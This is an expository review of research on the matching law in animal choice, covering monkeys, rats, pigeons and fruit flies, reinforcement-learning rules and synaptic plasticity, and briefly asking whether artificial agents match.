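Animals can change how they divide their choices within a few rewards, but most of the evidence for the matching law comes from totals over whole sessions, which hide such changes. Suppose a monkey chooses between a red option and a green one. Red gives rewards three times as often as green in the first half of the session and a third as often in the second half, so each color supplies about half the rewards overall. A monkey that followed the change closely would choose each color about half the time over the session, and so would a monkey that ignored the rewards and chose at random. Both would satisfy the matching law for the session. To tell them apart, researchers have to record every choice and reward in order.

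### A task in which the rewards keep changing

In *Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex*, Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004) trained two rhesus monkeys on a task of this kind, called dynamic foraging. On each trial, the monkey looked at a central cross while a red and a green target appeared on opposite sides of it. When the cross dimmed, the monkey looked at one of the targets and sometimes got a drop of juice. The colors swapped sides at random, so the monkey had to keep track of color instead of position.

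Each color had its own VI schedule. After switching colors, the monkey could not collect a reward until its second consecutive choice of the new color. This rule served as a changeover delay. Every 100 to 200 trials, the ratio of the two reward rates changed to 8:1, 6:1, 3:1 or 1:1 without any signal.

The monkeys roughly matched their choices to the rewards within each block of trials and adjusted soon after each change. When, by chance, one color gave more rewards than its average for a while, they also chose it more, although its schedule hadn't changed. An animal that relied on a long record of rewards would not do this.

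### From recent rewards to the next choice

Sugrue and colleagues explained this behavior by adding a fading memory to the matching law. Each reward adds 1 to the income of its color, and both incomes then shrink by the same fraction with every choice. A reward from n choices ago therefore counts for e^(−n/τ), where the time constant τ sets how long the memory lasts. The chance of choosing red is its share of the remembered income:

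P(red) = I_red/(I_red + I_green).

Suppose τ is nine choices. If red gave juice two and eight choices ago and green gave juice five choices ago, red's income is 1.21, green's is 0.57, and the chance of choosing red is 68%. If the monkey chooses green and gets juice, the chance of choosing red on the next trial falls to 44%. If it gets nothing, the chance stays at 68%, because both incomes shrink by the same fraction.

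As with the averaging window in melioration, an animal with a shorter memory reacts faster but is more easily misled by luck. To find the best compromise, Sugrue and colleagues simulated 250,000 choices for each value of τ they tried, using the same sequence of reward ratios the monkeys had faced. The model did best with a τ of about nine choices, earning 93% as much as an ideal chooser that knew the true reward rates. The monkeys' time constants were close to this value, and the monkeys earned slightly less than the model. With a τ of nine, the last nine choices carry 63% of the weight and the last 20 carry 89%.

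The monkeys' past choices mattered too. Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, gave two monkeys blocks of trials that differed in how often each option paid or how much. Once the monkeys had settled into a block, they undermatched the frequency of reward but matched its size. Lau and Glimcher then predicted each choice from the monkey's past rewards and past choices. A model of this kind can work as follows:

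1. Multiply each recent reward by a weight that depends on how many trials ago it came. Count rewards from red as positive and rewards from green as negative.
2. Do the same for recent choices, using a separate set of weights.
3. Add everything up, with a constant for any standing preference, to get a score x.
4. Convert the score to a probability with P(red) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose rewards from one, two and three trials ago have weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.36, and the latest choice has a weight of −0.5. The monkey got a reward from green three trials ago, a reward from red two trials ago, and nothing from red on the latest trial. The score is 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.26, which gives a 44% chance of choosing red. Without the weight for the latest choice, the chance would be 56%. A negative weight makes the monkey more likely to switch, which is useful on VI schedules.

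Lau and Glimcher found that recent rewards influenced monkeys' choices more than older ones. Their model had to include both past rewards and past choices to reproduce the monkeys' settled behavior, their adjustment after the rewards changed, and the order of their choices. Sugrue and colleagues had found that more elaborate models explained only slightly more of their monkeys' behavior. But because of the changeover delay, Sugrue and colleagues had counted the first two choices after each switch as one, which may have hidden some of the effect of past choices.

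### What parietal neurons encoded

The fading-memory model assigns each color a value on every trial, before the monkey chooses. Sugrue and colleagues used these values to look for a signal of value in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex that helps guide eye movements. They recorded from 62 neurons, each of which responded to targets in one part of the visual field.

In 43 of the neurons, firing varied significantly with the chosen color's share of recent income. On average, a larger share went with faster firing when the monkey was about to look at the target in the neuron's part of the visual field, and with slower firing when it was about to look at the other target. The neurons therefore carried information about the relative value of a place even when the monkey wasn't going to look there. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for differences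 in the speed, timing and accuracy of the eye movements. When only one target appeared, so that the monkey had no choice to make, recent rewards had no effect on firing.

These neurons probably don't store the value. Their signal disappeared at the start of each trial and built up again over several hundred milliseconds, whereas a memory of rewards has to last from trial to trial. The signal was also tied to places, while the monkey had to remember the values of colors. Sugrue and colleagues suggest that the area converts the value of a color into a place to look. The recordings fit that idea, but they don't show that changing the neurons' activity would change the monkey's choice.

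### Sudden changes of preference

A running average moves a little with each reward, so an animal that relies on one should shift its preference gradually. In 2001 Gallistel and colleagues reported that rats shifted their preference much faster than this seemed to allow. Neiman and Loewenstein (2013) describe the experiment and reanalyze its data in *Covariance-Based Synaptic Plasticity in an Attractor Network Model Accounts for Fast Adaptation*. Six rats pressed two levers for rewarding brain stimulation in two-hour sessions. In the most unequal condition, the levers delivered rewards after average waits of 7.1 and 62.5 seconds. The reward rates changed without a signal at a random moment in the middle 80 minutes of each session.

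Gallistel estimated that the rats adjusted about as fast as an ideal statistical detector of changes could. Such a detector compares how likely the latest rewards are under the old rates and under new ones. If a rat keeps pressing a lever that delivers a reward every 7.1 seconds on average, the chance of a full minute without a reward is about 1 in 4,700. If the average wait has risen to 62.5 seconds, the chance is 38%, so a minute without a reward is enough to detect a large change.

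This is strong evidence against slow averaging. A rat that averaged over several hundred rewards would keep its old preference for much of the remaining session. But a shift in an average with a time constant of 20 rewards would look like a jump on a graph of a two-hour session, because rewards came at up to about nine a minute. If the better lever went from supplying 90% of the rewards to supplying 10%, this average would pass the halfway point after about 14 rewards, or a minute and a half if the rat kept checking both levers.

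Neiman and Loewenstein showed another way for gradual learning to produce fast changes. In their model, rewards adjust connections between neurons a little at a time, but the length of a visit to each lever depends exponentially on the resulting preference. If x is the preference for one lever, and visits last T × e^x on average at that lever and T × e^(−x) at the other, moving x from −1.1 to 1.1 changes the division of time from about 1:9 to about 9:1. The model was consistent with the rats' behavior, including how fast they adjusted.

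An abrupt shift may also be only part of an animal's adjustment. In some sessions, Stoilova and colleagues reversed a 3:1 ratio of reward rates every 20 minutes for three rats. A statistical test for change points found that nearly every shift in the rats' choices coincided with a shift in their rewards. Yet the rats had still not fully adjusted after 20 minutes, which was enough time to collect about 100 rewards. A rat that simply detected the change and switched to the new ratio should have adjusted much sooner, as should a rat with a memory of only 20 rewards.

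Michael Davison and William Baum examined the effect of individual rewards in *Choice in a Variable Environment: Every Reinforcer Counts* (2000). Six pigeons worked through seven reward ratios in each session, in an irregular order. Blackouts separated the ratios, but no signal showed which ratio came next. Choice adjusted rapidly, and sensitivity to the current ratio leveled off after about eight rewards. Successive rewards from the same key had smaller and smaller effects, but a single reward from the other key always had a large effect.

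Fading memory predicts this difference. If the remembered incomes are 1.8 and 0.2, the bird chooses the richer key 90% of the time. Another reward from that key raises this only to 93%, while a reward from the poorer key lowers it to 60%. New rewards could change choice quickly, but older ones still influenced it. Davison and Baum's birds carried some of their preference over from one ratio to the next, and the effect was still visible after several rewards.

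### Fast and slow memories

Animals may undermatch in a changing task because older rewards still influence their choices. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (2019), Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues, including Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome, analyzed the behavior of Sugrue's two monkeys in the dynamic foraging task. They measured undermatching as 1 minus the slope of a line relating each color's share of choices to its share of rewards, and found values from 0.1 to 0.4. At 0.3, a color that supplied 80% of the rewards would get 71% of the choices.

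In one model, the monkey keeps a fast and a slow memory of the rewards from each color and takes a weighted average of the two. The fast memory covers a few trials, while the slow one covers many blocks. Over that many blocks the two colors yield about equal rewards, so the slow memory pulls choices toward an even split. This protects the monkey from overreacting to luck, though it can look like a failure to notice which color is better.

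The table illustrates the compromise for one option. The option's chance of reward is 30% in half the blocks and 5% in the rest, so the long-run average is 17.5%. The fast memory has a time constant of five trials. For simplicity, the slow memory is fixed at the long-run average, and the figures exclude the trials just after the chance of reward changes.

| Weight on the slow memory | Error from the pull toward the average | Error from luck | Typical total error |
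|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 11.3 points | 11.3 points |
| 25% | 3.1 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 75% | 9.4 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| 100% | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The estimate is most accurate when both memories count about equally. When Iigaya and colleagues ran their model on the schedules one monkey had faced, the model also earned the most with an intermediate weight on the slow memory.

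The monkeys' behavior fit this account. Their choices fluctuated less in sessions with more undermatching (correlations of −0.65 and −0.72), and they collected more of the available reward when their choices fluctuated less. The direct link between undermatching and reward was much weaker (correlations of 0.28 and 0.29), and only one of those two correlations was statistically significant.

Iigaya and colleagues next estimated the weight of each memory in each session, using time constants of 2, 20 and 1,000 trials. The slow memory had more weight when undermatching was stronger. They considered this inconclusive, because any preference that drifted slowly for other reasons would produce the same correlation. As a better test, they checked whether a monkey favored red after red had yielded more reward than green in earlier sessions. Past reward imbalances affected later color preferences,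 and the effect reached further back in periods when the monkey undermatched more. This suggests that the monkeys' memory extended over hundreds or thousands of trials.

This is good evidence for a slow memory, but weaker evidence that the monkeys undermatched because doing so earned them more reward. The weight on the slow memory generally grew as training went on, so the monkeys may have become more efficient through other effects of experience.

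When reward rates stay fixed, an animal that chooses at random with fixed probabilities earns the most by matching. In this task, the two colors together set up about 0.35 rewards per trial. At a ratio of 6:1, a monkey choosing this way would earn about 32.5 rewards per 100 trials by matching, 31.7 with undermatching of 0.3, and 27.8 by choosing each color equally often. (These figures ignore the changeover delay.) Moderate undermatching therefore loses only about 2.5% of the reward, which is a small loss in return for protection against a change in the rates.

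In a stable environment, the slow memory would also catch up with the current reward rates and stop pulling choices toward an even split. Iigaya and colleagues calculated that the best weight on the slow memory is larger when blocks last 10,000 trials than when they last 100. Their account therefore less readily explains why pigeons still undermatch after weeks on the same schedules, unless the birds' memory is even longer. In other tasks, undermatching often goes with a lower total reward, according to *Entropy-based metrics*.

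An earlier analysis of the same monkeys' choices and a separate experiment with mice also fit a mixture of memories. *Linear-nonlinear-poisson models of primate choice dynamics* (2005) found that the influence of past rewards on the monkeys' choices fell along a hyperbola, steeply at first and then slowly. *Exponential history integration with diverse temporal scales in retrosplenial cortex* (2023) found the same pattern in mice that licked one of two spouts for water, where the odds of getting water changed every 60 to 80 trials. Adding exponential memories of different lengths can produce a curve close to a hyperbola.

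### What happens during a break

A break without new experience can change an animal's preference if its memory of rewards decays hyperbolically, but not if it decays exponentially. Under exponential decay, every past reward loses the same fraction of its weight each day, so the ratio between the options stays the same. But animals sometimes return to an older preference after a break, an effect called spontaneous recovery.

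The temporal weighting rule explains this by weighting experiences by their relative recency. In a simple version, a day's experience counts in proportion to 1 divided by its age in days. Suppose only lever A gives rewards for 14 days, and then only lever B does for two. One day later, A has 56% of the weighted value. After 32 days it has 85%, because B's two days are no longer much more recent than A's 14.

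In an earlier experiment with this 14-day and two-day sequence, rats did not follow the rule and seemed to drift toward choosing both levers equally. Van Allsburg and Shahan (2025), in *Further examining how animals weigh conflicting information about reward sources over time*, looked for the reason in three experiments. Rats pressed two levers for food on concurrent VI schedules and then waited 1, 3, 8 or 32 days before a test. The results ruled out the idea that time alone makes rats choose at random, and the idea that this happens only when the rewards have changed during training. But the researchers could not distinguish a drift toward random choice from a partial return to the older preference, since both would move the rats toward an even split. Neither kind of memory yet explains what rats do after breaks of several days or weeks.

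### Staying and switching

All these models assume that an animal compares the rewards it has received from two options. *The active time model of concurrent choice* questions this assumption. In the model, a pigeon on two VI schedules decides only whether to stay at its current key or switch, based only on the time since its last peck, called active time. One process determines when the pigeon next pecks, and the length of the pause before that peck then determines the chance of a switch.

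The rule is useful because, on a VI schedule, the chance of food at a key rises with the time since the last peck there. Suppose a pigeon has just pecked the VI 20-second key, nine seconds after its last peck at the VI 60-second key. If it pauses for one second before its next peck, the chance of food is 5% at the current key and 15% at the other, so it should switch. If it pauses for ten seconds, the chances are 39% and 27%, so it should stay.

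Pigeons in three different procedures behaved in roughly this way. At the richer key, they were most likely to switch after short pauses and generally less likely after longer ones. At the poorer key, they usually remained likely to switch however long the pause. Charles Shimp had already shown that pigeons can tell with over 90% accuracy whether they have just paused for a short or a long time.

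Momentary maximizing requires more of the bird, which has to track the time since its last peck at each key. According to the 2024 paper, there is no evidence that the time away from the other key controls choice in these experiments. Hinson and Staddon's pigeons usually pecked the key with the better odds, but a rule based only on the latest pause could often lead to the same key.

If an animal is choosing between staying and switching, a two-key experiment has four schedules instead of two. Suppose a pigeon can peck a VI 40-second key or a VI 80-second key. At the VI 40-second key, staying is rewarded on a VI 40-second schedule and switching on a VI 80-second one. At the other key, these are reversed. In ordinary experiments, the four-schedule and two-schedule descriptions are equivalent, but an experimenter can make them differ by rewarding switches out of a key on a different schedule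 from stays at the other key.

The active time model accounted for four kinds of data, including matching and the timing of individual responses. Melioration, momentary maximizing and another model based on timing each accounted for fewer. But the active time model describes only settled behavior. It doesn't explain how a pigeon learns when to switch, or how Gallistel's rats adjusted so quickly to new reward rates, so it can't yet replace models in which animals remember rewards.

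Timing matters to monkeys as well. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* (2024) found that monkeys moving freely between two boxes relied on both recent rewards and an estimate of how long they had waited since their last choice. The researchers also simulated a much simpler animal, which switched boxes after a varying number of unrewarded presses, and found that its choices also followed the matching law.

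## Which learning rules produce matching?

A learning rule generally settles at matching if it adjusts choices to increase reward without accounting for how each choice affects later rewards. Some standard machine-learning algorithms behave this way, including one that engineers normally use to maximize long-run reward. A similar rule could operate at synapses, the connections between neurons. The best evidence for this comes from fruit flies.

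### Crediting only the latest choice

Seung (2004), in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum of policy search*, analyzed REINFORCE, a family of policy-gradient algorithms. These adjust the probabilities of actions directly, in the direction that raises reward. Suppose a learner chooses option 1 with probability p and option 2 otherwise. It stores its preference as the log odds, q = log[p/(1 − p)], which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, each choice changes the log odds by

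Δq = η × reward × (choice − p),

where "choice" is 1 for option 1 and 0 for option 2, and η is a small learning rate.

Suppose p is 0.7, η is 0.1 and every reward has size 1. A reward from option 1 raises the log odds by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and a reward from option 2 lowers them by 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Unrewarded choices leave them unchanged. The changes cancel when option 1 supplies seven rewards for every three from option 2. Option 1 then supplies 70% of the rewards and gets 70% of the choices, which is matching.

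The same argument works for any p. If I1 and I2 are the incomes from the two options, the average change in the log odds is η[I1(1 − p) − I2p]. This is zero when

I1/p = I2/(1 − p).

Each side is income divided by the probability of choosing the option, so the two returns are equal. The average change also equals ηp(1 − p) times the difference between the returns. The learner therefore meliorates, although it never calculates a return. Seung's proof also covers more than two options.

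### Crediting earlier choices

REINFORCE can also give credit to earlier choices by using an eligibility trace, a running sum of (choice − p) over recent choices. If p is 0.7 and the trace covers ten choices, the learner would choose option 1 seven times on average. If it has chosen option 1 nine times, the trace is +2, and a reward now raises the log odds by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

With a long trace, the learner can detect whether rewards become more or less frequent when it happens to choose option 1 more than usual. It can then estimate the marginal return, which a maximizer needs. Seung cites a proof by Jonathan Baxter and Peter Bartlett that, under certain conditions, reward times the trace on average approximates the slope of total reward. A learner that follows this slope upward tends toward maximizing, though it may stop at a local peak.

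Seung describes matching and maximizing as two ends of a spectrum. A short trace leaves out the delayed effects of a choice, which biases the estimate of the slope. A long trace includes them but also credits many choices that had nothing to do with the reward, which makes the estimate noisier. A short trace may work better when the learner has little time to learn or the rewards keep changing.

Seung's note is a mathematical argument and doesn't test whether animals learn this way. Seung also left open exactly how behavior departs from matching when the trace has an intermediate length. But the argument offers a reason an animal might match even if it would benefit from maximizing. The trade-off would also fit the money-machine experiments, in which people did worse when payoffs depended on more of their past choices.

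### A proof for any algorithm

Sakai and Fukai extended the result beyond REINFORCE. Let r1 and r2 be the returns on two options. If the learner chooses option 1 slightly more often, its average reward changes at a rate of

(r1 − r2) + [p × dr1/dp + (1 − p) × dr2/dp].

The first part is the gain from shifting choices to the option with the higher return while both returns stay fixed. The part in square brackets is the effect of this shift on the returns. When a maximizer uses both options, the whole expression must be zero. A learner that ignores the bracketed part stops changing its choices when r1 = r2, which is matching. The proof holds for any reward schedule and any algorithm that ignores the bracketed part and can smoothly adjust its choice probabilities.

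Their example is a task in which the chance of reward depends on the current choice and the one before it.

| | Chance that option 1 pays | Chance that option 2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| After choosing option 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| After choosing option 2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the learner chooses option 1 with a fixed probability p, regardless of its previous choice. Option 1 gives a reward only when the previous choice was option 2, so its return is 1 − p. The return on option 2 is 0.2p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 − 0.2p.

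| Share of choices to option 1 | Return on option 1 | Return on option 2 | Rewards per 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.40 | 40 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.35 | 45 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 40 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

A matching learner settles at choosing option 1 75% of the time, where the two options' returns are equal, but the best fixed probability of choosing it is 25%. At 25%, option 1 returns 0.40 more per choice than option 2, so a matching learner would choose it more often. The bracketed part of the expression is −0.40, because each additional choice of option 1 makes the next choice less likely to be rewarded. This cancels the 0.40 advantage, so a maximizer stays at 25%.

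A REINFORCE learner would need a trace of only two choices to find the best fixed probability here, since earlier choices don't affect the reward. With a trace of 100 choices, it would learn in the same direction on average, but each update would be about seven times as noisy.

### Which algorithms match

Sakai and Fukai simulated five algorithms on this task without giving them any record of the previous choice. Four of them matched:

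- Melioration works from running estimates of the two returns.
- Local matching chooses each option in proportion to its recent income, much like the fading-memory model of monkeys' choices.
- The direct actor adjusts its preferences directly from rewards, as in REINFORCE.
- The actor-critic also adjusts its preferences directly, but it compares each reward with a running average. The "critic" keeps the average, and the "actor" chooses.

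The fifth algorithm, Q-learning, didn't match. It estimates the return on each option and converts the difference into a choice probability:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(Q1 − Q2))).

Q1 and Q2 are the estimated returns, and β sets how strongly the learner favors the higher one. When the returns are equal, this formula gives a 50–50 split, whereas matching in this task requires 75–25. If β is 4 and the estimates are accurate, the learner ends up choosing option 1 about 61% of the time and getting 69% of its rewards from it, so it undermatches. But it earns about 35 rewards per 100 choices, ten more than a matching learner.

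With β at 32, the simulated Q-learner ended up choosing only option 2, which earns 40 rewards per 100 choices. A learner that almost never tries option 1 can't correct an estimate of it that is too low. Whether an algorithm matches therefore depends on how it turns experience into choices, and in this task the algorithms that matched earned less.

When a rule chooses in proportion to remembered rewards, its behavior depends on how often the learner reconsiders its choice relative to how fast it forgets. *Reinforcement with Fading Memories* (Xu and Yun, 2019) analyzes such a rule for options with fixed reward rates. A learner that reconsiders often almost always picks the best option. One that reconsiders rarely picks each option roughly in proportion to its reward rate, which violates the matching law when those rates are fixed.

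*The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) showed that actor-critic learning can account for both matching on VI schedules and a preference for the better option on VR schedules. The actor-critic still matched on modified VI schedules where another division of choices would have earned more, although in many practical situations matching earned nearly as much as the best policy. *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal* identifies one large class of such situations. For a forager that samples each option at a fixed rate, matching is often optimal when all the options replenish in the same way, but it can earn less than the best policy when they replenish differently.

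### When a matching learner also maximizes

In the two-option task, strictly alternating between the options earns an average of 0.6 rewards per choice, more than choosing option 1 with any fixed probability. Under alternation, option 1 always gives a reward when picked, and option 2 gives one 20% of the time. A learner can find this pattern only if its next choice can depend on its last one.

In reinforcement learning, the state is the information on which a choice depends. Here the state can be the last choice, so the learner keeps one set of preferences for after option 1 and another for after option 2. Given the state, each option's chance of reward is fixed and doesn't depend on the learner's habits. The part of the calculation that a matching learner ignores is therefore zero, so ignoring it doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

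The learner still has to consider which state its choice leads to. For a learner that alternates, having just chosen option 2 is worth 0.4 rewards more than having just chosen option 1, because a certain reward comes next. After choosing option 2, it can switch to option 1 for a reward of 1, or choose option 2 again for an average reward of 0.4 and stay in the state worth 0.4 more. Repeating option 2 is therefore worth 0.8 in total, less than the 1 from switching, so the learner should switch. An actor-critic can learn these values by having its critic estimate the value of each state.

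Sakai and Fukai tested the idea on a harder task, in which the chance of reward depended on the current choice and the previous two. A learner can earn at most about 64 rewards per 100 choices if it remembers none of its previous choices, 77 if it remembers one and 90 if it remembers two. The best pattern is to alternate two choices of option 1 with two of option 2. The actor-critic that remembered two choices reached the maximum. The actor-critics that remembered one or none earned less than the best possible with the same memory.

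Sakai and Fukai suggest that matching is common because animals rarely know which parts of their history matter. This fits the behavior of the pigeons that stopped matching once a light showed them whether their recent pecks met the requirement. The explanation's weakness is that it can also account for undermatching and overmatching, which Sakai and Fukai note could result from a wrong choice of state. The theory therefore needs independent evidence of what an animal keeps track of.

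### Matching at the synapse

Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung proposed a way for the brain to arrive at matching in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity* (2006). Synaptic plasticity is a lasting change in the strength of a synapse. In their theory, the change depends on the covariance between reward and neural activity, which measures whether the two tend to rise and fall together. One such rule is

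ΔW = η × R × (N − average N),

where W is the strength of the synapse, R is the reward and N is the activity of a neuron. Subtracting the average reward from R instead gives the same average change.

Suppose a neuron fires 12 spikes when the animal chooses option 1 and 8 when it chooses option 2. If the animal chooses each half the time, the neuron averages 10 spikes. If option 1 returns 0.6 rewards per choice and option 2 returns 0.4, R × (N − 10) averages 1.2 on option 1 trials and −0.8 on option 2 trials. The overall average is 0.2, so the synapse gets stronger. If a stronger synapse favors option 1, the animal will choose that option more often. Once the returns are equal, the positive and negative changes cancel, whatever share of choices each option gets.

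More generally, the covariance equals

p × (average N when option 1 is chosen − average N) × (r1 − r2).

For any neuron whose activity differs between the two choices, this is zero only when the returns are equal or the animal has abandoned one option. The derivation holds however the neurons are connected, provided that their activity affects reward only through the animal's choice. *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* showed that when learning is slow and there are two options, an option gains choices in proportion to how far its return exceeds the overall average, as in melioration. The details of the network affect only the speed of learning.

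Loewenstein and Seung also proved that a synapse can produce maximizing if its changes depend on the sum of the covariances between reward and all past neural activity. This rule corresponds to REINFORCE with a very long eligibility trace.

### What if the synapse gets the average wrong?

A real synapse is unlikely to subtract the average exactly. In the example with equal returns of 0.5, subtracting 9 spikes instead of 10 makes the average change 0.5 instead of zero, so the synapse keeps getting stronger until it reaches a limit. Still, Loewenstein (2008), in *Robustness of Learning That Is Based on Covariance-Driven Synaptic Plasticity*, found that inexact subtraction has little effect on choice.

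In his model, two groups of synapses compete, one for each option, and choice depends on their relative strength. An error that strengthens both groups has only a small effect on the ratio between them. Near an even split, the share of choices changes by about

1/(1 + 1.57γs)

percentage points for each percentage-point change in the share of rewards. Here γ is the uncorrected fraction of the average, and s describes how abruptly a synapse reaches its limit. With γ = 0.1 and a gradual limit (s = 1), an option that supplies 60% of the rewards gets about 58.6% of the choices. With γ = 0.5 and an abrupt limit (s = 4), it gets only about 52%.

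Both results are undermatching, the usual deviation from the matching law in animals. Loewenstein found that subtracting too much has the same effect, because either error pulls choices toward an even split. He acknowledged that undermatching doesn't prove the theory, since other models produce it too.

The error also makes the network less able to correct a built-in preference for one option. The synapses adjust until the preference disappears if the subtraction is exact, but part of it remains if the average is inexact. The effect can be large if the neurons' activity varies little from trial to trial. Imperfect plasticity could therefore contribute to both low sensitivity and bias in the generalized matching law.

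### A test in fruit flies

Fruit flies made it possible to test the theory in a known brain circuit. Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, put single flies in a Y-shaped chamber. On each trial, the fly started in an arm with clean air and chose between two odors, one in each of the other arms, by walking to the end of an arm. To reward a choice, the researchers used a half-second pulse of red light to activate the fly's sugar-sensing neurons, which they had genetically altered to respond to light. The fly ate nothing, so it could make hundreds of choices without getting full.

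A reward for each odor became available at random and stayed available until the fly chose that odor, as on a VI schedule. Eighteen flies each completed three blocks of 80 trials, with new reward probabilities in each block. Their choices followed the matching law with slight undermatching. The flies took 15 to 20 trials to adjust when the probabilities changed, and their choices depended on several past rewards. A rule of repeating rewarded choices and switching after unrewarded ones didn't describe their behavior well.

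Flies depend on a part of the brain called the mushroom body to learn about odors. There, cells that respond to odors connect to output neurons, whose activity makes the fly more likely to turn away from an odor. When dopamine neurons signal a reward, the active synapses between the odor cells and the output neurons weaken, so the fly becomes more likely to accept that odor. In a simpler task that rewarded only one odor, flies that lacked a particular dopamine receptor in the odor cells showed no detectable learning.

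Rajagopalan and colleagues compared learning rules in a model of this circuit. Rules that subtracted the expected reward, the expected odor signal or both produced matching. With a rule that subtracted neither, rewards could only weaken synapses, so the synapses for both odors eventually became very weak. The model then chose the odors about equally often, whatever the reward ratio. When the researchers fitted the rules to individual flies, a rule that subtracted expected reward did better on average than one with no subtraction. Flies that were fitted better by the rule with no subtraction also tended to undermatch more.

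In the most direct test, the researchers rewarded flies by activating a group of reward-related dopamine neurons instead of the sugar-sensing neurons. This should produce the same dopamine signal after every reward, however much reward the fly expects. Matching should then largely disappear if it depends on subtracting expected reward in these neurons.

| Baiting probabilities for the two odors | Prediction without subtraction | Result with direct dopamine reward |
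|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Preference levels off at about 75% | Significant preference, leveling off near the prediction |
| 80% and 20% | No preference | No significant preference |
| Changing over three blocks | Almost no response to the reward ratio | Much flatter response than with sugar-neuron reward |

The first two tests used eight flies each, and the third used 26. Flies had learned a clear preference in both of the first two tests when the researchers activated the sugar-sensing neurons instead. The difference probably wasn't due to the light activating the dopamine neurons less effectively, because both kinds of reward produced similar learning in a separate circular chamber.

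This is stronger evidence than a good fit to behavior, because the researchers changed one part of the proposed rule and choice changed as the model predicted. But they didn't record the dopamine neurons during the task, so they inferred the subtraction from behavior. They also acknowledged that more complicated plasticity rules could explain the results and that the source of the expected-reward signal was still unclear.

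Lozada-Perdomo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dual roles of Drosophila reward-encoding dopamine neurons*, found that activating all of a fly's reward-encoding dopamine neurons causes immediate aversion, even as the fly learns to like the accompanying cue. This aversion might have weakened the flies' preference for the better odor in the Y-shaped chamber. The similar learning in the circular chamber is evidence against a general failure to learn, but it doesn't rule out this effect. Recording the dopamine neurons while flies match would better test whether those neurons subtract expected reward.

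The fitting method from the 2023 experiment also couldn't handle rules in which a synapse's change depends on its current strength or on the activity of the receiving neuron. In *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues have since developed a method that can infer such rules from either neural recordings or behavior. It could help show whether the simple covariance rule approximates a more complicated one.

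### What remains unshown in mammals

Mammals have some of the components the theory requires. Many animals have neural signals that reflect the difference between actual and expected reward, and dopamine can strengthen behavior. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reports that mice learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a hole when doing so activates their dopamine neurons. But these findings don't show that matching depends on this difference, or that a covariance rule operates at the synapses that control choice. Researchers have not yet traced matching to particular synapses in a mammal, as they have in the fly. Neiman and Loewenstein fitted a model with covariance-based plasticity to rats, but their evidence was behavioral.

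Mammals might also match without changing their synapses. Rajagopalan and colleagues point to neurons that stay active between trials in proportion to an option's value, which could preserve a memory of reward. They suggest a test in which rewards no longer remain available until collected. A covariance rule should then lead an animal to choose only the option with the better odds, while another mechanism might produce probability matching. Mice often do something like probability matching in such tasks, which is a reason to doubt that they follow the rule exactly. But an animal may also keep checking the worse option because the odds sometimes change.

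Loewenstein and Seung proposed a more direct test, in which reward depends partly on random fluctuations in an animal's neural activity as well as on its choice. If synapses follow the covariance rule, equalizing the returns would no longer bring the covariance to zero, so the animal's choices should depart from matching. If the brain instead calculates incomes or returns in one place and makes random choices in another, the relation between rewards and choices should stay the same. Experimenters can already make reward depend on recorded brain activity, so the test is feasible in principle.

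Work on mice indirectly supports learning rules of this general kind. Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, studied 31 mice that learned over several weeks to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a striped pattern. A policy-gradient rule described their learning better than a standard rule that estimates the value of each action.

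The fitted rule subtracted a baseline from each reward. The baseline was negative in these mice, so an unrewarded choice made the mouse more likely to repeat its mistake. In Seung's version of REINFORCE, a constant baseline wouldn't move the matching point, because (choice − p) already averages zero, but it would change how the learner responds to individual trials. The mouse task had a correct answer on nearly every trial, so it couldn't be used to test whether the same rule would make mice match.

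## Do artificial agents match?

Some artificial agents match when given the kind of task that produces matching in animals. Nobody appears to have tried such a task on language models, so whether they would match is unknown.

During training, rewards change an artificial agent's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. After training, the parameters usually stay fixed, but the agent can still adjust to rewards while it acts, for instance by reading a list of its past choices and their results. An agent that matches at one of these stages may not match at the other. The proofs that simple policy-gradient learners settle at matching and the actor-critic simulations are both about training. Bandit experiments on language models test how trained models respond to rewards within a conversation.

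### Simulated organisms

J. J McDowell's alternative to matching theory, in which behaviors evolve by a kind of natural selection, runs on simulated organisms. Chi (2019), in *Monkey See Computer Do*, describes how they work. At any moment an organism has 100 potential behaviors, each a whole number from 0 to 1,023. One range of numbers counts as responding to the first option and another range as responding to the second. Each step goes as follows:

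1. The organism emits one of its 100 behaviors at random.
2. If that behavior earns a reward, the program picks parents from the 100, favoring numbers close to the rewarded one. Otherwise it picks parents at random.
3. Each pair of parents produces a new behavior. The program writes the numbers as ten binary digits and takes each digit from one parent or the other.
4. The program flips one digit in some of the new behaviors, as a mutation. The 100 new behaviors then replace the old ones.

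None of these rules includes a ratio of rewards. Yet on concurrent schedules the organisms' choices fit the generalized matching law with a sensitivity of about 0.8, the usual figure for animals. When the amount of reward varied as well, sensitivity was 0.83 to reward rate and 0.68 to reward amount.

Chi tested 15 artificial organisms on the dynamic foraging task that Sugrue's monkeys had done. They experienced 33 different reward ratios in 1,153 blocks of trials. Their average sensitivity was 0.534, compared with 0.57 for a monkey. They adjusted to each change in the ratio within about 20 trials, slightly faster than the monkey.

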